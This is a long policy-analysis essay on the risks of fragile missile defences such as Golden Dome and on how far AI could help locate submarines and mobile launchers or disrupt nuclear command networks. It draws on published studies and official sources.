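In *Defending America*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that building defences is both moral and prudent, because deterrence might fail by design, accident or miscalculation, and defences would then save lives. This is close to the damage-limitation argument that losing fewer cities matters. It is nearly the opposite of a view reported by Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog, that for a programme like Golden Dome "anything short of 100 percent success is failure". Costlow cites a 2006 estimate by RAND,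 a research organization, that a nuclear attack on the port of Long Beach in California could cost more than $1 trillion.

The argument that a defence is worth having because it could save some cities remains fairly strong even if the system is fragile, because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the defence. If a system has an even chance of working at all, and stops 80 per cent of warheads when it does, it stops 40 per cent on average, which is half the rate in tests but still much better than having no defence.

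However, the attack may not stay the same size. Peters expects a defence to force attackers to "go big". In the five-ports example, the attacker would send five warheads against an undefended country and 35 against a defended one. If the defence performed as expected, 17 or 18 would land, more than three times as many as without it. If it failed completely, all 35 would land.

Soofer recognizes that an attacker who sends extra warheads may do more damage than it intended, and counts this as another reason for the attacker to hold back. This is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but a defence meant to save some cities is for the case in which deterrence has failed and the larger attack is already on its way. Whether it saves lives then depends on whether the attacker had enough spare missiles to compensate for it, as Russia would and North Korea might not.

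### Three large nuclear powers instead of two

Peters describes mutual vulnerability as an agreement to hold each other's national existence hostage. It may work between two countries that both value their survival. Peters argues that it fails among three, because two of them together could carry out a disarming strike that neither could manage alone. The United States would then need a secure second-strike capability against the other two, which Peters thinks will probably require missile defences.

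Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues (2026) give the numbers behind this worry in *Defense Dossier*. The head of US Strategic Command puts Russia's arsenal at 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them strategic. The Pentagon expects China's to reach 1,500 by 2035. The United States had 3,748 in 2023, of which probably around 2,000 were inactive. Ellis adds that American restraint has not restrained China, which expanded its arsenal while American defences stayed small.

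Adding the Russian and Chinese arsenals together overstates the danger of a disarming strike. Russia alone has enough strategic warheads to aim five at each of America's 450 silos. The main obstacle is the American submarines at sea, and Chinese warheads would not help to find them. The two governments would also have to trust each other to keep a planned nuclear attack secret. Soofer also makes a better version of the argument, which is that after an attack by one rival, the United States might have too few weapons left to deter the other.

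An imperfect defence could be useful for protecting missile silos, because a missile force can lose most of its silos and still retaliate, whereas a single warhead can destroy a city. Interceptors that saved 50 of the 400 American silo missiles would be valuable. If they failed, the United States would be no worse off than without them, provided it had kept its other protections.

Soofer's proposal puts that condition in doubt, because it presents defences as a way to avoid building more nuclear weapons. If the United States bought interceptors instead of warheads and the interceptors failed, it would have neither a working defence nor the extra warheads. Schneider and colleagues would rather load stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers, which could roughly double the number of deployed strategic warheads within a few years. They cite a 2020 Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate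 that reaching 3,500 would involve a one-time cost to the Pentagon of about $100 million. More warheads would not protect a silo or a bomber base, but they would increase the retaliation that submarines at sea could deliver. Peters emphasises weapons but concedes that stability among three powers may also require political action.

### Whether a defence must cost less than the missiles it stops

Critics of missile defence often point to its poor cost-exchange ratio. A THAAD interceptor, which the US Army uses mainly against shorter-range missiles, costs about $12.7 million, while an Iranian ballistic missile costs $1 million to $2 million, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The objection goes back to 1985, when Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, set the test that defences should be "cost-effective at the margin", so that a rival gains nothing by adding missiles to overcome them.

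In *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow argues that failing this test shouldn't be enough to rule out a defence. The test assumes that the rival knows the true cost ratio, wants to spend the money, can afford to, and doesn't already believe it can beat the defence. No one applies the test to other weapons, either. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would surely cost far less.

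Costlow would compare the cost of a defence with the value of what it protects. If the United States stopped ten North Korean warheads on their way to major cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the missiles. In *Golden Dome*, Clark similarly asks what missile defences should be compared with when judging their cost-effectiveness, given that the present alternative is to threaten massive nuclear retaliation.

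This argument is convincing for an attack of a fixed size, but less so for a long competition with a rival that can keep adding missiles. The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who manages the Golden Dome programme, told Congress that using a limited supply of multimillion-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper missiles is "economically untenable" in the long term. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a CBO estimate that the system in Trump's order could cost $1.2 trillion and would still probably fail to stop an all-out attack. Soofer's more modest plan would cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year.

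Costlow's argument also does little to support a fragile system. Costlow keeps Nitze's two other tests, that a defence must be effective and that it must survive attack. The main example is a defence that can protect itself and defeat 200 missiles, which Costlow thinks would be worth having even if it cost more than the missiles. In a war, a fragile defence might fail both to protect itself and to defeat the missiles.

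Reliability matters just as much if we judge a defence by what it protects. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack on Long Beach during the system's lifetime, and the loss would be $1 trillion. A defence with a 50 per cent chance of saving the port is worth $25 billion in expected losses avoided. If a hidden flaw reduces that chance to 10 per cent, the defence is worth $5 billion. The full value would include lives, other targets and any attacks deterred, but the owner would still be paying for a system five times as effective as the one it had.

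## The case that a fragile defence harms its owner

Some critics of missile defence argue that a fragile system can leave a state worse off than having none, which is a stronger claim than that it is a bad purchase. The defence might invite an attack on itself, provoke rivals into building weapons to beat it, encourage its owner to take risks, or use up money needed for more dependable forces. Only some of these harms depend on fragility, and several also fall on the rival.

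### Defences that invite attack

The Reagan administration accepted the argument that a fragile defence invites attack, even while promoting its own missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Reagan had announced SDI, a research programme on defences against Soviet missiles, in March 1983. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period records that Paul Nitze set out the administration's thinking in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. According to Costlow, Nitze's criteria were that a defence had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself and cost-effective at the margin. In remarks reported by Time, Nitze said that defences unable to survive would be "tempting targets for a first strike".

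The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a presidential directive of May 1985, argues that a defence that is easy to destroy gives a rival an incentive to attack it first in a crisis. If the rival can launch 60 warheads and an intact defence would stop 50 of them, destroying the defence beforehand gets 50 more warheads through. The rival gains nothing by moving early if the defence would survive the attack or would have stopped no warheads anyway. The danger is therefore greatest when a defence would stop many warheads if left intact but is easy to destroy.

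The Pentagon's plan soon ran into this problem. In early 1987 it proposed 210 satellites carrying ten interceptors each, with up to 1,000 more on the ground. *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner of the National Security Council* criticized the Pentagon for covering survivability in half a page. The Pentagon had counted 32 Soviet missile interceptors and 20 anti-satellite weapons, but had left out reloads, a large laser and ballistic missiles that the Soviets could reprogram to hit targets in orbit. The Soviets could "punch a hole in our defense as it orbits the earth" without destroying every satellite.

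An attacker might need to destroy only the few satellites within reach of its launch site, because most satellites are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes a design in which 7,800 satellites could stop up to ten long-range missiles launched at almost the same time. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study by an American weapons laboratory, which found that small anti-satellite missiles had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptor satellites. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than those in the study, so the real advantage may be smaller.

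Other satellites would soon move into the gap, so the attacker would have to launch its missiles almost at once. American leaders would know this, so if they saw their satellites being destroyed, they would have good reason to expect nuclear missiles next, even if the rival only intended a warning. They might then decide to fire first, which would harm both sides. The harm could also reach other countries, because a nuclear explosion in orbit, one of the options Stein and colleagues discuss, would damage satellites regardless of who owned them.

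A rival might also get the defence to use up its interceptors in peacetime. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching research rockets whose exhaust looks like that of a nuclear missile. A highly automated system with only 15 seconds to decide might fire at them. Faster software would help the defence intercept real missiles but leave less time to recognise that a rocket was not one.

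Some weaknesses don't invite an early attack. Decoys and other penetration aids travel with the missiles, so a rival that relies on them has no need to strike the defence beforehand. A rival that can exploit a software flaw at the moment of launch can also wait, unless it fears that the owner will soon find and repair the flaw. The argument applies to defences that an enemy can disable in advance, and it depends entirely on those defences being fragile.

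### Weapons built for the defence's best case

Rivals may respond to a defence long before any crisis. Glaser and Fetter studied the Clinton administration's plan for 100 interceptors in Alaska, which could grow to 250 at two sites, in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2001). The system was meant to stop missiles from North Korea, Iran and Iraq. They thought it had little chance of working, because any state that could build a long-range nuclear missile could also build the penetration aids to defeat it. They still expected Russia and China to react strongly.

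Even 250 interceptors could have mattered to Russia, which had more than 6,000 deployed warheads. A surprise American attack could have left it with only about 150, and those would then have had to get past the defence. Glaser and Fetter expected Russian planners to assume the worst and give the American system the benefit of the doubt. The planners would also consider the larger defence that the same radars and satellites could later support. If the United States deployed the system, its leaders presumably believed it would work, so Russia would need to do enough to convince them, as well as itself, that its missiles would get through.

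China had only about 20 long-range missiles. Glaser and Fetter predicted that it would try to build at least one warhead for every interceptor the United States built, even if its leaders understood that the defence was imperfect.

Glaser and Fetter also give a formula, intended for a possible treaty, that shows how much worst-case planning can matter. Let *p* be an interceptor's single-shot kill probability and *f* the fraction of the rival's warheads that it could still launch after a first strike. Each interceptor then cancels *p*/*f* of the rival's deployed warheads. If a tenth of the warheads would survive and the rival assumes that interceptors work nine times in ten, it needs nine extra warheads per interceptor, or 900 to offset 100 interceptors. If the interceptors actually work one time in ten, 100 extra warheads would be enough, but the rival would have 900, all of which it could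 use if it struck first.

One can work out what this does to the owner. Suppose a rival wants 50 warheads to land and expects the defence to stop 80 per cent. It builds 250. If the defence performs as expected, 50 land, as they would have with no defence at all. If the defence stops only half, 125 land, and if it fails completely, all 250 do. In general, the number that land changes by a factor of

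(1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*),

where *a* is the share the defence actually stops and *b* the share the rival expected it to stop. The owner loses whenever *a* is smaller than *b*, at least against a rival rich enough to compensate fully. A rival that could only afford 100 warheads would leave the owner better off as long as the defence stopped more than half of them.

Even a reliable defence can provoke a build-up that leaves its owner in roughly the same strategic position as before, but with less money. A fragile defence can leave its owner in a worse position. Glaser and Fetter were nearly certain that a full-scale defence against Russia and China would fail, and concluded that the United States would get "all the costs but none of the benefits".

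The Congressional Budget Office made a similar point in May 2026 about the size of attacks rather than arsenals. Chomsky, in *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*, quotes its view that a national defence might deter small raids but "could also prompt a peer adversary to increase the size" of them, as the attacker did in the five-ports example. General Guetlein rejects the office's analysis, saying "They're not estimating what we're building," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. His objection to the cost estimate is serious, but the office's point about raids would apply to any design that a larger attack could overwhelm.

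Rivals can also build different kinds of weapons to get around a defence. In October 2025 President Putin announced tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that steers itself. Facini and Stewart (2025), in *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, note that when Russia unveiled both weapons in 2018, it justified them as ways to overcome American missile defences. Interceptors in orbit cannot hit a torpedo or a cruise missile. Facini and Stewart therefore think that the United States could end up more vulnerable even if Golden Dome worked.

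Poseidon would take far longer than a missile to cross an ocean, so it is a poor weapon for a disarming strike. It mainly makes retaliation harder to prevent. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop it, so this harm doesn't depend on the shield being fragile. A fragile shield would make matters worse, though, because the ordinary missiles would get through as well.

The rival suffers too, because it has to pay for the extra weapons and may take dangerous precautions with the ones it has. Glaser and Fetter expected Russia to keep more missiles ready for immediate launch, which would make a mistaken launch more likely. In 1995 Russian radar operators had already taken a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. The added risk also weakens the case for using a fragile defence against accidents. The defence would make unauthorized launches more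 likely, and a launch from a single submarine could easily be too big for a limited system to stop.

Nitze's cost criterion was meant to prevent this kind of reaction. A week after Nitze's speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam recorded in a dictated note that the Soviets were already arguing that SDI would force them to build more missiles. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disliked the criterion because the first stage of any system has large fixed costs, which are hard to include in a comparison of one interceptor with one warhead. Tobey and Steiner thought Weinberger had a point, but warned that dropping the criterion would invite the charge that SDI encouraged a Soviet build-up. In a memoir cited by Costlow, Nitze later wrote that American technology could not meet the criterion at the time.

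A rival's reaction to a defence can depend on what it knows about the defence's weaknesses. Glaser and Fetter suggest that Russia might feel safer if the American sensor network were visibly weak, since it could then defeat the system by attacking the sensors. Russia would have less reason to build more warheads, but more reason to attack early in a crisis. If nobody knows about the weakness, the rival will build weapons to overcome a defence that is weaker than it appears.

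### Whether rivals would have expanded anyway

Supporters of missile defence reply that critics have cause and effect the wrong way round. The Heritage Foundation says the United States is now building defences because its adversaries keep improving their missiles and expanding their arsenals. The dates partly support this. Russia unveiled Poseidon seven years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, and China also began building its new silo fields before that order. Glaser and Fetter themselves thought China would probably modernize even if the United States built no defence, and claimed only that a defence would make the expansion larger.

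It's hard to tell how much a defence enlarges an opponent's arsenal. The United States deployed 44 interceptors rather than 250, yet China went from about 20 long-range missiles to an arsenal of about 620 warheads of all kinds. Stein and colleagues count 320 silos in its three new fields. This buildup is far larger than China needed to overwhelm 44 interceptors. Chinese planners may have been preparing for a much bigger American defence, as Glaser and Fetter would predict, but they may equally have feared a disarming strike or wanted an arsenal that matched China's status. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* adds that "arms race" and "strategic stability" have no agreed definitions, which makes claims about either hard to test.

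Poseidon is somewhat better evidence for the critics. Russia could already overwhelm the American defence with ordinary missiles, so a torpedo that goes around missile defences makes most sense as insurance against a much better defence. It may also be partly for show. On balance, American defences have probably had a clearer effect on the kinds of weapons rivals build than on how many they build.

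If the rivals would have expanded their arsenals anyway, a fragile defence did not cause the larger threat, and this argument against owning one is much weaker. The defence would still have to cope with the larger arsenals.

### Leaders who trust the defence too much

A defence could also harm its owner by encouraging the owner's leaders to take more risks. Glaser and Fetter doubted that a limited defence would make American leaders much bolder, because the leaders would have to think it almost perfect and would know that nobody had tested it against the real threat in realistic conditions. But Glaser and Fetter warned that if leaders were mistakenly confident in the defence, it would make the country less safe by encouraging "an overly risky foreign policy".

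For example, a president might accept at most a 1 per cent chance of losing a city over some dispute. If the president believes the defence would stop a missile nine times in ten, a 10 per cent chance of attack may seem acceptable. If the defence really stops only one missile in five, the chance of losing the city is 8 per cent, eight times the president's limit. The factor of eight is the same ratio as before, (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*), except that *b* is now the interception rate the owner believes the defence has.

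A fragile system is especially likely to cause this mistake because its test results are good. News from other wars can make the mistake more likely. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* argues that well-publicized interceptions over Israel and Ukraine have misled people about missile defence in general. The systems used there protected particular sites against slower or shorter-range weapons. Trump's promise of a nearly perfect shield suggests that national leaders can share this optimism, though they might be more cautious in a crisis than in a speech.

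Overconfidence in a defence could occasionally help. Glaser and Fetter point out that a small nuclear state might be easier to deter if it thought American leaders believed themselves invulnerable. They gave this little weight in 2001 because they expected such states to have only missiles that the United States could destroy on the ground. The effect may matter more today because North Korea has mobile long-range missiles, some at a base that Stein and colleagues say is disguised as a golf course. But if North Korea doesn't back down, the United States will have taken a larger risk while relying on a defence that may fail.

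A war that began this way would harm both sides, and probably American allies near the fighting. The cause would be a mistaken belief that the defence was reliable. A government that knows its defence is poor has no reason to take more risks because of it. A very good defence could also make leaders reckless, but it would at least provide the protection they expected.

### Forces the money could have bought

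Every defence uses money that could have gone elsewhere, whether or not it is fragile. Glaser and Fetter estimated that the Clinton plan would cost $60 billion, less than 2 per cent of the defence budget over the years of deployment, and thought an effective system might be reasonable insurance at that price. The budget office's estimate for Golden Dome works out at $60 billion a year for 20 years, before adjusting for inflation.

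According to Defense One (2026), most of the money in that estimate would go on interceptors in space. Each satellite would last about five years, so the government would have to replace about a fifth of them every year. If engineers discovered a serious flaw, the government would have to choose between buying more satellites that might not work and letting the defence disappear while the engineers worked on a repair.

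Facini and Stewart would rather spend the money on sensors, communications and defences against shorter-range missiles. This seems a sensible hedge against fragility, because a sensor that detects an attack is useful even if every interceptor misses. Glaser and Fetter preferred cheaper ways to reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, such as sharing warning data with Russia and fitting missiles with devices that could destroy them in flight. Those would need trust between the two governments that is hard to imagine at present.

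This harm falls mostly on the owner, and its rivals benefit. It could spread to both sides if the owner neglected its submarines or warning systems, since a government that doubts its second-strike capability is more dangerous in a crisis. However, the argument holds only if the money would otherwise have gone to better forces. Congress gave Golden Dome about $25 billion in a 2025 law, and might not have voted the same amount for submarine maintenance.

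Guetlein has said that lowering the cost of each interception will require new technology, including AI. If the technology does lower it, the argument about money will become much weaker. The other three arguments will not, because a cheap defence can still attract an attack, provoke a rival or mislead its owner, and a government could build more of it before finding out whether it works.

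## Whether AI can find and disable hidden nuclear forces

A missile defence would have far fewer missiles to intercept if the attacker first stopped most of the rival's missiles from being launched. To do that, the attacker would have to find submarines and missile trucks whose crews are trying to stay hidden, or cut those crews off from their orders. AI will probably help with both. Based on the published evidence, it should help more against trucks than against submarines in the deep ocean, but it is still far from giving an attacker the near-certainty it would want.

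### What sensors can pick up under the sea

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines to remain dependable second-strike forces for at least another 20 years. Pimpale thinks a state with strong enough AI could locate nearly all of a rival's submarines within two to four years. They disagree much less about what each sensor can do now, and the figures below come from both.

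| Method | What it measures | Published range | Limit that software cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Sound from the submarine's machinery and propeller | Against a slow submarine, 1–6 km for an array towed by a ship and 5–63 km for a large array on the seabed | The submarine may be quieter than the sea around it |
| Active sonar | The echo of a sound pulse | 3.5–5 km in the Yellow Sea; perhaps 50–100 km for the largest low-frequency systems | The pulse reveals the searcher from much further away |
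| Magnetic detector | The hull's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum sensors | The signal falls with the cube of distance |
| Radar satellite | Traces of the submarine's wake on the surface | No reliable figure for a slow, deep submarine | The wake may be too weak at the surface |
| Laser satellite | Light reflected from the hull | Depths of up to about 200 m | Cloud blocks the light |
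| Underwater drone | Depends on the sensor it carries | One design could travel 560 km at 19 km/h, or 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h | The drone runs out of energy |

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to listen for submarines. It doesn't give away the searcher's position, so attack submarines rely on it to hunt in hostile waters. But nuclear submarines have become so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Underwater conditions also vary widely. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and near Hainan a small change of direction can make a sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker.

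AI can help separate the faint sound of a propeller from the noise of passing ships, if some trace of it reaches the microphones. Listening for longer also helps, but only up to a point, because moving water scrambles sound waves. Stefanick reports that neural networks for sonar still perform worse as the signal gets fainter, and that the best ones also use conventional models of ocean physics. Pimpale agrees that better sonar processing alone would probably leave submarines with the advantage they have today.

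Software can do even less for magnetic detectors. A detector needs eight times the sensitivity to double its range, and it would then also respond to many more decoys.

Pimpale is more optimistic about detecting wakes, because progress depends mostly on signal processing and on understanding the ocean, and AI could do much of that research. Radar works at night and through cloud, and it can already detect shallow, fast submarines. But in Chinese simulations, the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. American and Soviet scientists began working on wake detection in the 1970s, but Stefanick knows of no evidence that anyone has made it a dependable way to search the open ocean.

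A laser can detect even a stationary submarine, but clouds block it, and they cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to 80 per cent of the time. Pimpale argues that an attacker who chooses the date can wait for good weather. The attacker would still need clear skies over every submarine at once, and no submarine could be too deep for the laser to reach.

A new kind of sensor could do more than better software to reveal hidden submarines. A submarine's reactor gives off neutrinos that nothing can block, but these particles hardly interact with matter, so detecting them takes huge equipment. One existing neutrino detector contains 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale thinks new physics might allow far smaller detectors but admits the idea is speculative.

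### Why one detection is not enough

A detection shows where a submarine was at one moment. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine up to 3.6 kilometres away. If the submarine is moving at 10 kilometres an hour and the weapon arrives an hour after the detection, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres. The attacker would need at least eight weapons to cover that circle. With a six-hour delay, it would need about 275.

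An attacker therefore needs continuous tracking, or a way to detect every submarine again shortly before the strike. Stefanick calculates how long a search might take, using the same round numbers for China and for Russia. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres of sea near their own coast, and ten American attack submarines search for them at 10 kilometres an hour. Stefanick makes several assumptions in the searchers' favour:

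- They detect everything within 10 kilometres and have no false alarms.
- They know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in.
- Nobody tries to stop them.

If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they move, they can enter water that the searchers have already covered, and it takes about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular one. The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180.

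One can use the same model to estimate how much AI would have to improve the search. Doubling the detection range would halve all these times. The ten searchers would need about 290 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding all five submarines, so to do it in one day they would have to sweep the sea about 290 times as fast. Better sonar software is very unlikely to achieve that. Satellites could cover the area quickly enough, but that would help only if their sensors could detect slow, deep submarines. The model also represents a wartime search, and fewer submarines would be at sea in the peacetime attack that Pimpale describes.

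A searcher can avoid most of this work by following a submarine from when it leaves port, as American crews did with Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out the distance, and it needs to be faster than its target while staying quiet. Stefanick doubts that the United States will regain such an advantage in speed and quietness over China or Russia. The United States also has fewer attack submarines, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

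Analysts disagree about how far the advantage has shrunk. ASPI's *China's deep difficulty* (2025) argues that US submarines are still far quieter and more reliable than any other country's, and rejects claims that China is about to overtake the United States. But a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. Both may be right, because an attacker with much better submarines could still fail to find one of its opponent's.

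The hunters also have to avoid detection. If they have a 1 per cent daily chance of finding a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors have a 3 per cent daily chance of finding the hunters, the defender is three times as likely to succeed first. A missile submarine can also lead its follower past friendly sensors on the seabed, which Cold War analysts called delousing. Such sensors are easier to install and maintain near home, where they can also collect months of recordings for training an AI system. This is Stefanick's main reason for expecting the technology to favour the submarines' owner.

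Drones could replace some of the attack submarines, but they don't have the endurance to follow a submarine for a whole patrol, so they would have to work as a relay without knowing where the submarine would go next. Stefanick estimates that covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones if they can signal to one another over 10 kilometres, plus many more in transit or under repair. If AI made drones ten times cheaper, a state might be able to afford that many. But the submarine could probably hear a signal that carried 10 kilometres, and with so many drones in the sea, the rival could find some of them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy adds that some sensors would have to be in contested waters, where the rival could sabotage them.

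Software that tracks submarines links successive detections into a path, and with enough false alarms it can produce paths for submarines that don't exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose its targets however much computing power it has. AI can raise that limit by rejecting more false alarms, but it cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

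### How far a launcher can move between looks

The best-known failed search on land is the 1991 hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Loss (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* that coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against the launchers in 43 days, and that their crews reported destroying about 80. An official American survey could not confirm that any had been destroyed. Most of the objects the aircraft hit seem to have been decoys, or tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on infrared and radar.

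Image recognition and satellites have both improved enormously since then. A radar satellite in low orbit passes over a given place within minutes. A launcher can drive away before the next satellite arrives, a gap called the revisit time.

Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a satellite passes every 30 minutes. Analysing the image and sending the position to a weapon takes 5 minutes, and the missile takes another 10 minutes to arrive. In the worst case, the image is 45 minutes old when the missile lands, and the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The table shows what happens if the attacker improves the system.

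| System | Age of the image at impact | Furthest the launcher could have gone | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 minutes | 30 km | 2,830 km² |
| Instant analysis | 40 minutes | 27 km | 2,230 km² |
| Continuous coverage | 15 minutes | 10 km | 310 km² |
| Both | 10 minutes | 7 km | 140 km² |

Instant analysis reduces the area by only about a fifth, while continuous coverage reduces it by almost nine tenths, so AI that makes satellites cheaper might matter more than AI that recognizes trucks faster. Pimpale thinks both the United States and China could build a radar constellation with continuous coverage by 2030. Such a constellation could follow a truck from its garrison, so the software would not have to pick the truck out from thousands of others until it drove into a tunnel or under a bridge.

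Researchers disagree about how exposed mobile launchers are. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argued that the United States and others were increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) replies that such work vastly underestimates the difficulty because it implicitly assumes that crews operate their missiles badly. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a crew could stay under cover during each pass and move between passes. This would work well against a few satellites but poorly against continuous coverage.

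CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran, which significantly reduced Iran's ability to fire ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers. These attacks show that nuclear forces need better protection than they used to, but neither attacker had to destroy every target. Israel benefited from each launcher it destroyed, even though Iran still fired missiles at its cities. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the campaign would have been a disaster for Israel.

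### What models say about Chinese forces

Analysts estimate how many weapons would survive an attack using exchange models, which combine the number of weapons, the chance that the attacker finds each one and the chance of destroying it. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, applied a simplified model to a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and to American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, calculated that the United States and China could each badly damage the other, but that under some conditions the United States might still reduce the damage it would suffer.

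In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) found that China's DF-31 mobile missiles might not survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal. Li doubted, however, that a proposed American radar system could track them continuously if China took fairly simple precautions. The missiles could be vulnerable even without continuous tracking, because an attacker with enough warheads can bombard the whole area that a launcher might be in.

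In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu concludes that China has a very low standard for effective deterrence and aims to ensure that an attacker can never be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear forces. This approach can work even for a state whose forces are quite vulnerable. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 24 mobile launchers and a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one it finds, four or five will survive on average. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is less than 1 per cent.

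But if both figures rise to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 24 is 62 per cent. A deterrent based on the attacker's doubt can therefore weaken quickly as the attacker's sensors near perfection. Wu's and Milne's calculations also predate much of China's recent expansion. CSIS argues that China remains more vulnerable than its now much larger number of warheads suggests, because it has concentrated on building silos.

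### Disrupting command networks

AI is well suited to searching software for flaws because it can read enormous amounts of code. Pimpale expects nuclear command networks to contain many flaws because much of their software is old. Many of these systems are not connected to the internet, but that does not fully protect them. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, also reached computers that were offline.

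The attacker would not have to disable the network permanently, because a delay of even 15 to 30 minutes could be long enough to destroy missiles in their silos. A cyber operation might also be cheap and go undetected until the day of the attack.

However, an attacker cannot count on the attack working. Probing the network risks discovery, which would let the defenders repair the flaw. They might also remove the flaw by accident in a routine update. Defenders can use AI to look for flaws too, and they have the advantage of knowing their own systems.

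The networks are also too complicated to predict. Shanahan writes that no model or simulation can capture how the whole American network would behave in a real crisis. If its own operators cannot model it, a foreign attacker probably cannot either. Some connections would probably survive an attack anyway. Pimpale thinks cutting off silos might be impossible if their owner has buried enough cables.

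AI tools inside or near the network could create new weaknesses. Shanahan worries more about leaders having false confidence in the information they receive than about a machine launching missiles. Under stress, people tend to trust automated systems too much, and an error in one AI model could spread to others that use its output. A rival could cause such errors deliberately, for example with fake recordings of political leaders. But a confused government might conclude that it was under attack and launch its weapons, which a rival planning a disarming strike would want to avoid.

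### How AI helps the hider

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argues that AI favours deception. He and a colleague had suggested in 2019 that deception might prove to be AI's "killer app". The argument has a sound basis, since the searcher has to work from data that the hider can partly control. The hider can also concentrate on a few weapons, while the searcher has to examine a whole country or ocean.

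A navy can already deceive an enemy at sea by recording one of its own submarines and playing the recording through an underwater loudspeaker. In shallow water, sound loses some of its distinguishing features over long distances, which makes the fake harder to recognize. Russia has advertised an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres, though it is unclear how well it works. Stefanick expects AI-generated sounds to be only an incremental improvement, since a plain recording may be good enough.

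On land, a state can deploy inflatable or wooden decoy launchers and hide real ones in tunnels. It can also try to fool the rival's recognition software directly. In 2017 researchers at Google showed that a printed sticker could make image-recognition software label a banana as a toaster. A similar pattern on the roof of a launcher might make it look like a bus, although the pattern would have to be made of metal or another reflective material to fool radar. Testing is also hard for the hiding state, because it cannot try the pattern on the rival's software and must use a substitute.

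Jamming can blind a radar satellite with noise or add false targets to its image. Adding false targets uses less power but requires knowing the satellite's position very accurately. Jamming may also show the searcher roughly where to look.

The searcher's best response to decoys is to combine different sensors, as Pimpale proposes. A decoy that sounds like a submarine may leave no wake and have the wrong magnetic field, and a wooden launcher may look right in a photograph but not on radar. A decoy that fools every sensor costs much more to build. But, as with layers of missile defence, the sensors could fail together if a single program interprets all their data and is fooled.

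Deception also helps only the forces using it at the time. A launcher parked in its usual garrison in peacetime gains no protection from tunnels 100 kilometres away. Geist's argument is therefore most convincing for a state that keeps some of its forces hidden at all times, and weaker for one that plans to hide them only when a crisis begins.

### What mistakes cost the searcher

At sea, a false alarm mainly delays the search. If a crew meets a false contact every ten hours of searching and spends two hours investigating it, the search takes about 20 per cent longer. If it meets one every hour and spends three hours on each, the search takes four times as long, and Stefanick's 180 days become about two years. The defender can cause such delays with cheap decoys, and each extra day gives its sensors another chance to detect the searchers.

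An attacker striking mobile launchers has no time to investigate, so each false alarm uses up a weapon. Suppose its software examines 100 launchers and 100,000 other large trucks, recognizes 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other trucks for launchers. It would report 99 real launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks. Firing one warhead at each would use about 1,100, well over half of the roughly 1,750 that the United States probably had in active service in 2023. The explosions would also kill people along roads all over the country, so the death toll would not be as low as Pimpale thinks accurate weapons would allow.

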